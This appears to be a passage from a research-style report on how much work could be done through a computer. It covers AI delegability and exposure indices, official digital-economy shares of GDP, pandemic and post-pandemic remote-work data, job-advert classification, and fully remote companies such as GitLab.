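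Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tested how much the results depend on O*NET by substituting a European list of occupational skills. The world share barely changed, at 38 percent, but the relationship between a country's share and its income weakened by about a third. The gap between rich and poor countries therefore appears with both lists, but its size is less certain than its direction. A European list also can't correct for how people work in a poor country such as Burundi.

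### Weighting tasks by time

In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how much time workers in 876 occupations spend on their tasks, which O*NET does not report. They multiplied how often a worker does a task by how long it takes each time. They took the frequency from O*NET's surveys and converted it into times per day.

For the durations, they had GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, compare pairs of tasks within an occupation and choose the one that takes longer. They did not rely on its estimates in minutes, because these had added up to more time than people work. A standard optimisation method then found durations that respected the ranking and filled a working day of seven hours:

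Σ(frequency per day × duration) = 7 hours

The sum includes all the tasks in the occupation. The eighth hour of the usual workday allows for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list.

For massage therapists, for example, 44 percent of tasks are exposed to AI under the weighting that Eloundou and colleagues used, which counts tasks central to a job twice as much as others. The exposed tasks include writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. By the new estimates, they take up only 16 percent of the therapists' time, since most of the day goes on massage. For forest and conservation workers, the exposed share is 29 percent of tasks but only about 4 percent of time.

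For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, weighting tasks by time instead raises the exposed share. Only 37 percent of their tasks are highly exposed to AI, but these take up an estimated 89 percent of their time, because they include analysing statistics and calculating premiums. The tasks that AI would help with least, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, are numerous but take little time.

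Weighting by time lowered exposure in most occupations and raised it in the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the list. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, including bookkeeping clerks and travel agents. The new entries included actuaries, economists and statisticians.

The direction of these corrections is more reliable than the percentages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the ranking of durations by asking 52 workers in five occupations to rank their own tasks. The estimated order matched the workers' combined order about as well as a typical worker's did. But all five were office occupations, such as lawyers and software developers, so the check did not cover massage or forestry. In 64 percent of occupations, no set of durations fitted the whole ranking, so the researchers had to drop some comparisons.

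### What does this imply for the delegability index?

The same researchers compared their time estimates with the ratings that other studies use as weights. Frequency ratings had a statistically significant relationship with the time ranking in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and there the relationship was usually negative, presumably because people do short tasks often. Importance ratings had a significant relationship in 504 occupations, and importance multiplied by frequency had one in 575, although this last test covered only the central tasks of each job.

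The Agent Delegability Index uses the best of the three simple substitutes for time, but in about a third of occupations even that had no reliable relationship with estimated hours. The index also understates differences in frequency. If two tasks are equally important, one that a worker does every hour gets seven times the weight of one she does once a year, although she does it more than a thousand times as often. Yearly tasks usually take longer each time, which offsets some of the error.

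If weighting tasks by time affects delegability as it affects exposure, the world share is probably somewhat below 35.2 percent, because most of the world's workers are in occupations with low scores. The gap between rich and poor countries would probably widen. No one has recalculated the index this way, and the change might be modest, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were correcting cruder weights than the index uses. Giving every task in an occupation equal weight raises the world share only to 38.6 percent, a much smaller change than replacing Sonnet with Haiku. But for a single occupation, the weights can matter more than anything else, as with the actuaries.

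### Do exposure and delegability pick out the same jobs?

The delegability index has a correlation of 0.93 with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little to the exposure scores, and they accept that it adds little for ranking occupations.

Jobs that people can do from home are also mostly the ones exposed to AI. Gallacher (2024), in *Remote Work and AI*, compared Dingel and Neiman's scores with a measure of AI exposure based on the abilities each occupation requires. Across 22 broad groups of US occupations, exposure accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the share of jobs that could be done from home. His draft is preliminary, but the result makes sense if both measures mostly detect work with information. Robots affect different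 work, and the delegability index has a correlation of −0.74 with an earlier measure of exposure to robots.

### What workers hand over in practice

None of these measures shows which tasks people give to AI. The Anthropic Economic Index does, but only for Claude, by matching conversations to O*NET tasks. Anthropic reports that a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but that people were using Claude for only 33 percent. Part of the gap is work people do with other companies' models, and part is work for which they don't yet use AI.

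The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) added a survey of about 9,700 regular users, who estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than recorded AI use in their occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could now do a share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did, and they often said it lacked judgment and trust.

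These users are not typical workers. About 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent were women. People who regularly use an AI product probably also think more highly of it than people who tried it and stopped.

Anthropic's usage data also show how much people delegate to Claude. The company calls a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task and contributes little beyond instructions or corrections. In September 2025, it reported that 77 percent of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software was automated, compared with about half on its chat site. By February 2026, both kinds of use had shifted slightly towards collaboration.

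How much people delegate to a model depends on the product as well as the task. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, a tool in which the model works as an agent, had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so the product explains much of the difference.

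## How much of national output is digital?

Several governments publish an official figure for the digital share of national output. For both the United States and China, the usual figure is about 10 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), yet people could do 37 percent of US jobs from home. Both figures can be right because the first depends on what a firm sells and the second on how its staff spend the day.

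GDP is the sum of the value added by every producer in a country. *Value added* is the worth of what a firm produces minus what it buys from other firms and uses up in production. A baker who turns $4 of flour into a $10 cake adds $6, which goes to wages, profit and taxes. The digital share is then

digital share of GDP = value added by digital producers / GDP

and the result depends on who counts as a digital producer.

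### Core and broad definitions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a set of nested definitions to the G20 governments in *A Roadmap Toward a Common Framework for Measuring the Digital Economy* (2020). The *core* digital economy consists of firms that produce digital content or information and communications technology (ICT), such as computers, software and telecoms. The *broad* digital economy adds every firm that relies on digital inputs or gains significantly from using them. An app-based taxi company relies on them, while a family hotel that takes bookings online gains from them without relying on them. The OECD acknowledges that this distinction is fuzzy.

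Saudi Arabia publishes its figures in these tiers. According to Zawya's *Digital economy makes up 16% of Saudi Arabia's GDP in 2024*, which summarises an official bulletin, core producers contributed 2.7 percent of GDP, firms reliant on digital inputs 2.4 percent, and firms that gain from them 10.9 percent. The Saudi digital economy is therefore between 2.7 and 16 percent of GDP, depending on which tiers are included.

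The US definition is slightly wider than the core. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, sets it out in *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023). The definition includes hardware, software, digital services that customers pay for (such as cloud computing and telecoms), and the federal agencies that directly support the digital economy. It also includes e-commerce, but only the seller's margin. If an online shop buys a coat for $60 and sells it for $100, the $40 counts, minus the shop's other costs, but the making of the coat does not.

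### The official shares

By this definition, the US digital economy produced $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10.0 percent of GDP, and provided 8.9 million jobs, according to BEA's *How Big Is the Digital Economy?* (2023). Software made up 24 percent of the total, telecoms 18 percent and e-commerce between businesses 16 percent. Without that e-commerce, the digital economy would be 8.4 percent of GDP.

After inflation, the US digital economy grew by 7.1 percent a year from 2017 to 2022. In 2020, the digital economy grew by 6.5 percent while GDP shrank by 2.2 percent. Cloud services grew fastest and more than tripled in five years.

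The 2022 figure is the latest for the US, as BEA announced in July 2024 that it was ending its digital economy account. BEA's *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* lists the account among the products affected by budget or resource constraints. The 2022 figure is lower than the 10.3 percent that BEA had earlier published for 2021, but BEA revised its underlying data in between. The difference does not mark a decline, since the digital economy grew faster than GDP in 2022.

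China's core digital industries added 14.1 trillion yuan of value in 2024, or 10.5 percent of GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). Their share was 9.9 percent in 2023. The bureau's definition is wider than the OECD's core definition because it includes businesses that depend entirely on digital technology and data.

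China's National Data Administration puts the whole digital economy at 49 trillion yuan in 2025, about 35 percent of GDP, according to China Daily's *China's digital push accelerates* (2026). The core digital industries made up just over 10.5 percent of GDP. Most of the difference comes from industries that use digital technology but sell something else.

| Country | What counts | Year | Share of GDP |
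|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ICT, paid digital services and e-commerce margins | 2022 | 10.0% |
| China | Core digital industries | 2024 | 10.5% |
| China | Core industries plus digital activity elsewhere | 2025 | About 35% |
| Saudi Arabia | Core producers | 2024 | 2.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | Core producers plus firms that rely on or gain from digital inputs | 2024 | 16% |

The digital share of GDP does not always rise. BusinessWorld's *Digital economy share of GDP steady at 9.8%* (2026) reports that the Philippines' digital economy grew by 5.4 percent in 2025, but its share of GDP was 9.8 percent, the lowest since the country's statisticians began compiling it in 2018. The trend has been clearer in rich countries. The OECD (2024) found that the ICT sector across 27 of its members grew by 6.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, about three times as fast as the whole economy.

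### Where does a bank belong?

Suppose an online bank has no branches and all its staff work at computers. Its services are worth $100 million a year. It pays $25 million for cloud computing and software subscriptions and $5 million for other inputs, so it adds $70 million of value. The cloud and software firms spend $10 million of their $25 million on electricity and other supplies, and so add $15 million.

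| Measure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Core digital economy | The software firms' $15 million |
| Broad digital economy | That $15 million and the bank's $70 million |
| Jobs feasible from home | Nearly all the bank's staff |
| Digitally delivered trade | Whatever the bank sells online to customers abroad |

The bank's own $70 million is outside the core because the bank sells loans and payments rather than digital products. None of BEA's categories includes banking, yet people could do 76 percent of US jobs in finance and insurance from home. Insurance, law, accounting and most of government are also outside the core, though much of their work could be done from home. These exclusions are the main reason the core share is so far below the share of jobs that could be done remotely.

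The core also includes work that must be done in person. Digital product manufacturing supplied 34 percent of the value added of China's core digital industries in 2024. In the United States, manufacturing provided 9 percent of the digital economy's jobs and retail another 8 percent. A phone assembler works in the digital economy but can't work from home, and some jobs that can be done from home, such as loan officer, are outside the digital economy. The 10 percent is therefore not a subset of the 37 percent.

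Classifying firms by their main activity also distorts the digital total. Under the codes Britain uses, an engineering company that also sells software is classified only as an engineering company, so its software is not counted. *Defining and Measuring the UK Digital Economy* (El-Rayyes, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the British government, proposes a second tier for such mixed firms if they also use more digital inputs than traditional firms do. A bank that sells no digital products would still be outside both tiers.

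China's 35 percent and the 37 percent of US jobs that can be done from home are close only by coincidence. A car factory that runs on software can add to the Chinese figure, even though hardly anyone on its assembly line could work from home.

### Services sold over a network

Trade statisticians come closer to measuring what people can do through a computer, because they classify services by how the seller delivers them. *Digitally delivered services* are services that a supplier in one country sells to a customer in another over a computer network, such as streaming, online finance or remote legal advice. The World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) estimates that exports of these services grew 10 percent to $5.26 trillion in 2025. That was 15.2 percent of world exports of goods and services, and about 55 percent of exports of commercial services. Europe supplied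 just over half of the digitally delivered exports.

*Digitally deliverable services* are those that sellers could deliver over a computer network. An architect's services count even if she flies out to present her drawings in person. *Digital economy and technology*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), puts deliverable services at 56 percent of all services exports in 2025. The OECD's *Monitoring global services trade* (2025) puts the share at about 55 percent in 2023, up from 43 percent in 2005.

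UNCTAD's figures for exports of digitally deliverable services add up to about $5.5 trillion, so the WTO's estimate would mean that sellers delivered roughly 96 percent of these services over a network. This seems too high to take literally. No one records how each service reached its buyer. The WTO's *Digitally Delivered Services Trade Dataset* explains that the WTO reallocates ordinary trade figures with a model and checks the results against business surveys. BEA's *Digital Economy* explains that BEA publishes only the deliverable figure for the United States because the actual delivery method is unknown for many services.

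In the least developed countries, digitally deliverable services are only 15 percent of services exports. This fits the finding that jobs in poorer countries involve less computer work. But exports are a small part of an economy, and exported services are more digital than the rest because haircuts, childcare and house repairs rarely cross borders. The WTO also counts the full price of exports rather than the value sellers add, so its 15.2 percent is not comparable with a share of GDP.

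### Free services, falling prices and software as an input

GDP leaves out most of what people get from free digital services, because it values things at the price customers pay. Search, email and online maps are free to users. Advertisers pay for many of them, but national accounts treat that spending as a cost of whatever the advertiser sells. If a family stops buying $30 road atlases and uses a free app, GDP falls, even though the family may have better directions. The OECD puts free services outside the digital economy, in a separate tier called the digital society.

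GDP also leaves out the yearly value that households get from the digital devices they own. If a company rents out a computer, the rent counts towards GDP each year, but a family's laptop counts only when they buy it. In *Introducing Consumer Durable Digital Services into the BEA Digital Economy Satellite Account*, Bridgman, Highfill and Samuels estimated this missing value. Including it raised the measured growth of the US digital economy between 2005 and 2021 from 6.4 to 6.9 percent a year.

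Falling prices hide growth in a different way. Between 2005 and 2021, US GDP grew by only 1.7 percent a year after inflation. If prices in the two had moved together, the digital share would have roughly doubled:

7.8% × (1.064 / 1.017)¹⁶ ≈ 16%

The actual share in 2021 was 10.3 percent. Digital products had become about a third cheaper relative to prices in general, so people bought much more of them with only a slightly larger share of their income. Falling prices can also make a growing activity look as if it is shrinking. The value of world trade in telecoms services fell by 1 percent in 2024, although data traffic kept growing, and the WTO attributes the fall partly to lower prices.

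Software that a firm buys as an input is harder to classify. When the bank pays for a software subscription, the accounts subtract the payment from the bank's value added and include it in the supplier's sales. This avoids counting the same money twice, but the payment is a poor measure of how much the bank depends on the software. The bank spends $25 million on cloud computing and software, but without them it might be unable to sell any of its $100 million of services.

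Firms also write software for their own use. Because it has no sale price, statisticians estimate its value mainly from what the work costs, so they need to know who does it. According to *Data Is Not Oil, Bacon, or Gold* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, Goodridge, Haskel and Edquist found that official figures left out 43 percent of the employment that goes into making software and data. They also found that the missing part was growing faster than the measured part. Counting it would raise GDP as well as the digital share.

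### What has the AI boom changed?

Companies have been spending heavily on data centres to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, in *Economic impact of AI* (2026), estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom.

Adding the extra 0.7 points to BEA's 10.0 percent would be wrong, because investment is a type of spending and much of this spending goes on imported equipment. When a US company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $30,000. The accounts subtract imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. North American trade in goods that AI depends on, such as chips and servers, grew by 32 percent in 2025, according to the WTO.

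Official statistics leave out some of the income from these chips that belongs in US output. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays other companies, mostly abroad, to make them. Epoch AI estimates that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and that they have therefore understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. It thinks the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. These are one organisation's estimates, but they suggest that a measured digital share could be either too high or too low.

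AI prices are also falling much faster than prices for earlier digital products did. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If customers bought ten times as much of the same service in a year when its price fell thirteenfold, they would spend 23 percent less on it. AI could therefore do far more of the economy's work while its share of output barely changed.

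The data centres need builders, electricians and power stations. The rise from 0.7 to 1.4 percent measures what companies spend on computing capacity and doesn't show how much more work people or AI systems now do through a computer.

### How much output could someone produce from a screen?

The core share could be higher or lower than the share of output that someone could produce through a computer, because it includes phone factories and excludes banks. The broad share is closer to a maximum, but only if statisticians count every firm that makes real use of software, and it then includes a lot of physical work. For example, it may include a farm with satellite-guided tractors, where workers still have to repair fences.

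A better measure would divide each firm's output according to how much of it a person at a screen could produce. An alternative measure in the OECD's roadmap comes closer to this by covering everything that customers order or receive digitally. But a sofa ordered online still has to be made in a workshop and delivered by van, so only the digitally delivered part of that measure would be relevant. The worldwide estimates of digital delivery cover only trade.

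Until someone makes such an estimate for whole economies, wages are a better guide than the digital share of GDP to how much people could produce on a computer. Jobs that can be done from home account for 46 percent of US wages, a figure that includes loan officers' pay but not phone assemblers'.

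## What did the pandemic show about running an economy online?

In spring 2020, governments closed workplaces to slow the spread of Covid-19, and within weeks millions of people were working from home for the first time. The closures were the closest thing yet to a test of how much of an economy can run through computers. US output fell by roughly 9 percent in half a year, a severe recession but a smaller fall than many economists had predicted.

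Epoch AI puts the fall in US GDP from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020 at 9.2 percent. Its rounded levels, $20.9 trillion and $19.1 trillion a year, imply 8.6 percent, but the difference is too small to matter here. The number of people who worked from home is much less certain.

### How far did work move home?

In May 2020, 35.4 percent of US employees were teleworking because of Covid-19, according to *How Remote Work is Reshaping the Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2025). This excludes people who had worked from home before the pandemic and continued to do so. *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2020 survey of people who had stayed in work throughout. Of these, 31.6 percent always worked from home and another 21.9 percent did so sometimes or rarely, so the share was about a third, or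 more than half if occasional home working counts.

Economists also disagree about how large this rise was. Much of the evidence comes from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly online survey that Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis began in May 2020. They compared it with an older government survey in which Americans record how they spend a day, and estimated that working from home rose about eightfold in 2020. Researchers at AEI, a Washington think tank, objected that the two surveys are not comparable and estimated that the rise was about threefold. If people worked 7 percent of paid days at home before the pandemic, an eightfold rise would bring the share to more than half, and a threefold rise to about a fifth.

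The shift to working from home was uneven across education levels. In 2020, Americans with a graduate degree worked 59 percent of their full days at home, compared with 31 percent for those with no more than a high school education, according to Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*.

Epoch AI suggests that the fall in output may have come largely from the millions of people who stopped working, and that moving everyone else home may have hardly reduced it. This is plausible, but many of those who stopped working were waiters, cleaners and shop staff, whose jobs could not be done online. Their lost output therefore matters in judging how well an economy can run through computers. Epoch AI also considers a simpler explanation for the mild fall. People may always have been able to do much of this work at home, and went to the office because they were slightly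 more productive there.

### Who kept working on site?

In October 2020, nearly half of the people who had stayed in work never worked from home. Some jobs still tie people to a place. From October 2023 to September 2024, only 1.9 percent of workers in transport and moving goods did any remote work in a given week, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The share was 2.4 percent in construction and mining occupations and 3.4 percent in farming, fishing and forestry, compared with 43.5 percent in management, business and finance. The share was 6.5 percent among the lowest-paid tenth of workers and just under half among the highest-paid tenth.

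People working from home depended on people who still worked on site. An accountant working from her kitchen needed others to run the power station, repair the phone line, deliver her food and wash her father in his care home. Some physical work also moved into her home rather than online, as she now cooked her own lunch and looked after her own children during the day. GDP excludes this unpaid work but had included the paid cooking and childcare it replaced.

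### What did the output figures miss?

GDP is a poor measure of the quality of remote services, and public schools are the clearest case. Pupils don't pay for lessons, so statisticians value public schools mostly by what they cost to run. A teacher on full pay therefore adds about as much to GDP over video as in a classroom, even if the children learn much less.

Dingel and Neiman's method classified nearly all US teachers as able to work from home. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) agree that a kindergarten teacher can teach a virtual class, but they found that employers advertise remote work for teachers less often than for almost any other occupation. Citing anecdotal evidence, they add that remote kindergarten teaching was very taxing for staff and that schools abandoned it as soon as normal schooling resumed.

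Output figures can similarly fail to show when telehealth care is worse, since an insurer may pay the same fee for a video consultation as for a clinic visit. Licensing also limits telehealth. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that state rules can make it costly for medical professionals to advise patients in other states.

Some of the losses from remote office work may appear slowly. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that less experienced remote workers are especially likely to miss feedback and mentoring. A company that trains its new staff badly may not notice for years, so output in 2020 would reflect almost none of this loss.

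GDP also missed some benefits. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 27 countries in which home working saved the average full-time worker about two hours of commuting a week in 2021 and 2022. It also cites an experiment in which call-centre applicants would have accepted 8 percent less pay, on average, for the option of working from home. These gains went to workers, while much of the loss from poor remote lessons or consultations fell on children and patients, whom surveys of workers don't cover.

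### How much home working lasted?

Americans worked about 26 percent of full paid days at home in July 2026, by the SWAA's estimate. The figure moves by a few points from month to month. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) gives 24.5 percent for January and 26.9 percent for March.

Over the year to August 2026, 12 percent of full-time employees worked at home every day, 26 percent worked at home on some days, and 62 percent worked entirely on site. In May 2026 the fully remote share was 11.1 percent (Barrero, Bloom and Davis 2026, *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers*).

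These figures fit together. If those who split the week spent two and a half days at home on average, 100 full-time employees would work 500 days a week, and the number at home would be

12 × 5 + 26 × 2.5 = 125 days, or 25 percent

The share of a workforce that counts as remote depends on the measure. In the same workforce, 12 percent of people always work at home, 38 percent work at home at least once a week, and 25 percent of all workdays are worked at home.

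Barrero and colleagues say home working has stabilised since about 2023, but it may still be falling slowly among people with a graduate degree, who worked 36.0 percent of their days at home in 2024 and 32.7 percent in the first months of 2026. The Census Bureau's annual survey shows a similar decline. The share of Americans who worked mostly from home was 5.7 percent in 2019, 13.8 percent in 2023 and 12.9 percent in 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Where Americans are still working from home*.

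Many people who could work from home still don't. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gives the share for 2024–25, which is almost exactly Dingel and Neiman's estimate for 2020, though being able to work at home doesn't necessarily mean being able to do the whole job there. Barrero and colleagues find that people who have worked from home since 2020 would like to do so for about half a day more each week than they get.

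### Why do official surveys give lower numbers?

Most official surveys show much less home working than the SWAA. For 2023, the estimates for American workers were:

| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey | People whose usual way of getting to work is to work from home | 13.9% |
| Current Population Survey | Share of working hours spent at home | 14.3% |
| American Time Use Survey | Share of full workdays spent at home, from diaries | 19.8% |
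| SWAA | Share of full workdays spent at home, from an online panel | 28.7% |
| Household Pulse Survey | Share of workdays at home, with answers covering anyone in the household | 29.1% |

The lowest figure, from the American Community Survey, counts only fully remote workers. The survey asks how a person usually got to work and tells them to choose the method they used for most of the distance, so someone who works at home for four days and drives to the office on the fifth should answer that they drove. Buckman and colleagues found that the SWAA's equivalent figure for 2023, 16.9 percent, was only three percentage points higher.

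The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, is harder to reconcile. Until late 2023, its questions on home working first mentioned the pandemic, which may have led people to leave out home working unrelated to Covid-19. Buckman and colleagues tested this by giving some SWAA respondents the official questions and others a version that left out the pandemic and also counted work in a coffee shop or at a friend's house. The new wording raised the reported share of hours worked at home by 3 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

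That experiment also suggests that much of the gap comes from who answers rather than from how the questions are worded. If 3 points is 15 percent of the original figure, the official questions produced a share of about 20 percent among the SWAA's online respondents, compared with 14.3 percent in the official survey. Part of the difference in who answers is that the official figure excludes the self-employed, who work from home more.

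People who answer online surveys may well work from home more than others. Barrero and colleagues acknowledge that their survey misses people who never use a computer or smartphone, and may over-represent people comfortable with technology. The polling company Gallup points out that the SWAA is entirely online, while interviewers conduct the Current Population Survey by telephone and in person. Decker (2026) cites these differences in *How Many People Work From Home?* to argue that an estimate of 27 percent is too high.

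Employers' answers support a figure closer to the SWAA's. In November 2024, the Atlanta Fed asked senior managers how many of their full-time staff worked from home. Their answers implied that 20 percent of workdays were at home, compared with 22 percent for similar employees in the SWAA. The time-use diaries' share also moved closer to the SWAA's, from about 20 to 25 percent, when Buckman and colleagues counted any day with at least two hours of work instead of six. The true share of US workdays at home is probably between a fifth and a quarter.

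Even an exact figure for working from home would miss much of the work that people do through a computer. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *Remote Work from the Office*, surveyed college-educated Americans and found that on roughly half of their days in the office, they worked entirely alone or on video calls, mainly because their teammates were in other offices or at home. On those days they commuted but dealt with their colleagues much as remote workers do. The finding is preliminary and covers only people with degrees, who spend more time at computers than most.

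### What do 600 million job adverts show?

Hansen and colleagues studied what employers offer rather than where people say they work. They analysed 598.8 million online job postings from January 2014 to June 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The data company Lightcast collected the postings from job boards and employers' websites. The researchers counted a job as remote if the employer offered a new recruit at least one remote day a week, so their measure combines fully remote and hybrid jobs.

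Searching for keywords makes many mistakes, because adverts can contain the right words without offering remote work. A carer may work "from home care facilities", and a British employer may ask for a Home Office permit. The economists instead paid people to mark whether each of 10,000 short passages from adverts offered remote work. Three people read each passage, and the economists used the resulting 30,000 labels to train DistilBERT, a small, freely available language model. They then ran the model on all 3.4 billion passages in the collection and counted an advert as remote if the model found an offer of remote work in any of its passages.

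The model's labels differed from the human readers' on about 2 percent of the passages held back for testing. It was as accurate as the best general models from AI companies, and it cost $2.80 per million passages, compared with $1,350 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But only about 2 percent of passages in the full collection offer remote work, so a model that labeled every passage as not offering it would also be right about 98 percent of the time.

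A better test is how often the model is right when it finds an offer of remote work. Hansen and colleagues estimate that it would be right 63 percent of the time across the full collection, compared with 55 percent for the best general models. These estimates may be too low, because the economists chose many of the test passages to be confusing. The results also match official surveys well across occupations, with correlations above 0.9. The model is therefore a good guide to which jobs and employers offer more remote work, but a less certain guide to the exact share.

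| Country | Remote share of job postings, 2019 | Remote share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| Australia | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| United States | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Canada | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| New Zealand | 0.8% | 5.9% |

These figures apply the American mix of occupations in 2024 to every country, so differences in the kinds of jobs on offer can't explain why the British share is two and a half times New Zealand's. By June 2026 the British share had risen to nearly 17 percent, while New Zealand's had fallen from its 2023 peak.

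About 10 percent of US job adverts offer home working, far below the 38 percent of full-time employees who work at home at least one day a week. Employers may allow home working without advertising it, or settle it during hiring. The Council of Economic Advisers adds that remote workers may leave their jobs less often, which would make remote work less common among vacancies than among existing jobs. After spring 2020 the share of people working from home fell as workplaces reopened, but the share of adverts offering it kept rising.

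### Do suitability ratings predict who works remotely?

Hansen and colleagues compared the adverts with Dingel and Neiman's ratings of which occupations people could do entirely from home. In occupations rated as suitable, employers offered remote work in 16 percent of US adverts on average in 2025, but the share ranged from almost none to 59 percent. In occupations rated as unsuitable, the average was 4 percent and the highest share was 38 percent. About a third of adverts for travel agents, whom the survey answers wrongly excluded, offered remote work both before and after the pandemic.

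The ratings still separate the extremes well. Hansen and colleagues sorted US occupations into five groups by how often adverts offered remote work. In the highest group, 95 percent of adverts were for occupations rated as suitable for remote work, compared with under 4 percent in the lowest. The ratings are much worse at predicting what a particular employer will do. Across about 75,000 employers, the share of an employer's adverts in suitable occupations explained only a fifth of the variation in how much remote work it offered.

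Similar companies often make opposite choices about the same work. In 2022, the aerospace companies Boeing and Lockheed Martin both offered remote work in about half of their adverts for managers. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about a tenth. Among carmakers hiring engineers, Honda cut the share of adverts offering remote work from about 33 percent to 6.5 percent over the same period, while General Motors raised its share to 36 percent. Differences between broad industries explained only 9 percent of the variation in how often US employers offered remote work.

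Companies that offer remote work in one occupation also tend to offer it in others. Hansen and colleagues looked at adverts for jobs that Dingel and Neiman had rated as impossible to do from home. Of these adverts, 13.0 percent offered remote work if the employer also offered it in some other occupation, compared with 1.2 percent if the employer did not. The employer explained 69 percent of the variation in how often adverts offered remote work, while the occupation explained 24 percent. Some of this may reflect companies pasting the same paragraph on flexible working into every advert. But the adverts also agree with the Flex Index, an independent record of company policies. Companies it lists as fully flexible offered remote work in 37.5 percent of their adverts on average, against 6.9 percent for those it lists as fully on site.

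Hansen and colleagues conclude that, for many occupations, suitability for remote work results from choices about how to design jobs and run an organisation, and that treating it as a technological limit is misleading. The evidence supports this for office work, where employers with the same technology and the same kinds of staff make very different choices about remote work. It doesn't extend to jobs such as roofing, which can't be done from home.

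### What did 2020 test, and what did it not?

The pandemic tested whether people who already had jobs could do them remotely. Roughly a third of American workers mostly could, though with losses that GDP understates. They had usually learned the work in person and already knew their colleagues and customers, which probably made remote work easier for them than for a company starting from nothing.

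The pandemic also tested how fast working practices can change. Video calls and shared documents had existed for years, but few employers had used them to run whole departments. As the Council of Economic Advisers notes, no employer could have found out alone what happens when large parts of an industry work remotely at the same time. Employers found out in 2020, when many of them switched to remote work at once, and much of the change lasted.

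The pandemic did not test an economy without people on site, because a very large part of the workforce kept driving lorries, staffing hospitals and running power stations. Output fell by about 9 percent even with those people at work. If they had stayed at home too, it would have fallen far more, and many of the people working from home would soon have had no food or electricity.

The pandemic also did not show what would happen if the supply of remote labour grew enormously, as it might if AI systems could do this work. An accountant who went home in March 2020 did about as many hours of accounting as before. Epoch AI took the mild fall in output as evidence that remote labour can easily replace other kinds, but the accountant's work at home replaced only her own work in the office. That is little evidence about whether a thousand more accountants could make up for a missing driver.

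## Can a company run with no offices?

A *fully distributed company* has no central office, and all its staff work remotely. Some companies have worked this way for years, which makes them a harder test of how far people can run an organisation through computers than the employers that sent their staff home in 2020.

GitLab sells software that programmers use to write, test and release code. GitLab's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists its head office address as "Not Applicable" on the cover. The company had about 2,580 staff in January 2026, and its revenue over the previous year was $955 million, or about $370,000 per person.

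Automattic, which owns the website builder WordPress.com and the blogging site Tumblr, has worked this way since 2005. It is private and doesn't publish its accounts. Its *Press* page listed 1,955 staff in May 2024, and by May 2026 the job board Remote First Jobs listed 1,458. That is a weak source, but the fall fits the layoffs Automattic announced in 2025. The *Press* page also named San Francisco as the headquarters, although Automattic had closed its office there in 2017 because so few people used it.

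eXp is an estate agency, so it shows whether the model works outside software. According to eXp World Holdings' *Form 10-K* (2026), its 1,834 employees support about 83,000 agents, most of them independent contractors, who use online systems instead of local branches. The company also has its own 3D virtual environment, where agents meet and train. It only partly fits the definition, because it leases a corporate office in Bellingham, Washington, and some small offices elsewhere.

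| | GitLab | Automattic | eXp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Software for programmers | Websites and blogs | Estate agency |
| Employees | About 2,580 | About 1,460 | 1,834, plus 83,060 agents |
| Countries | 60 | 82 | US, Canada and 27 others |
| Yearly revenue | $955 million | Not published | $4.77 billion |
| Yearly profit or loss | $56 million loss | Not published | $23 million loss |

eXp's revenue makes it look much larger than it is, since 93 percent goes on commissions and other payments to agents. What remains is about $180,000 per employee. The losses are weak evidence against working without offices. GitLab's operations brought in far more cash than they used, and eXp blames higher legal, staff and technology costs and lower income from its agents.

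### How do people who never share a room make decisions?

GitLab writes its working rules in a handbook that anyone can read online and any staff member can edit. Its programmers propose changes to shared files in writing, through merge requests, which colleagues can comment on before someone accepts them. Staff divide work into the smallest useful pieces, so each proposal is quick to check. By January 2026, GitLab had released a new version of its software every month for 172 months.

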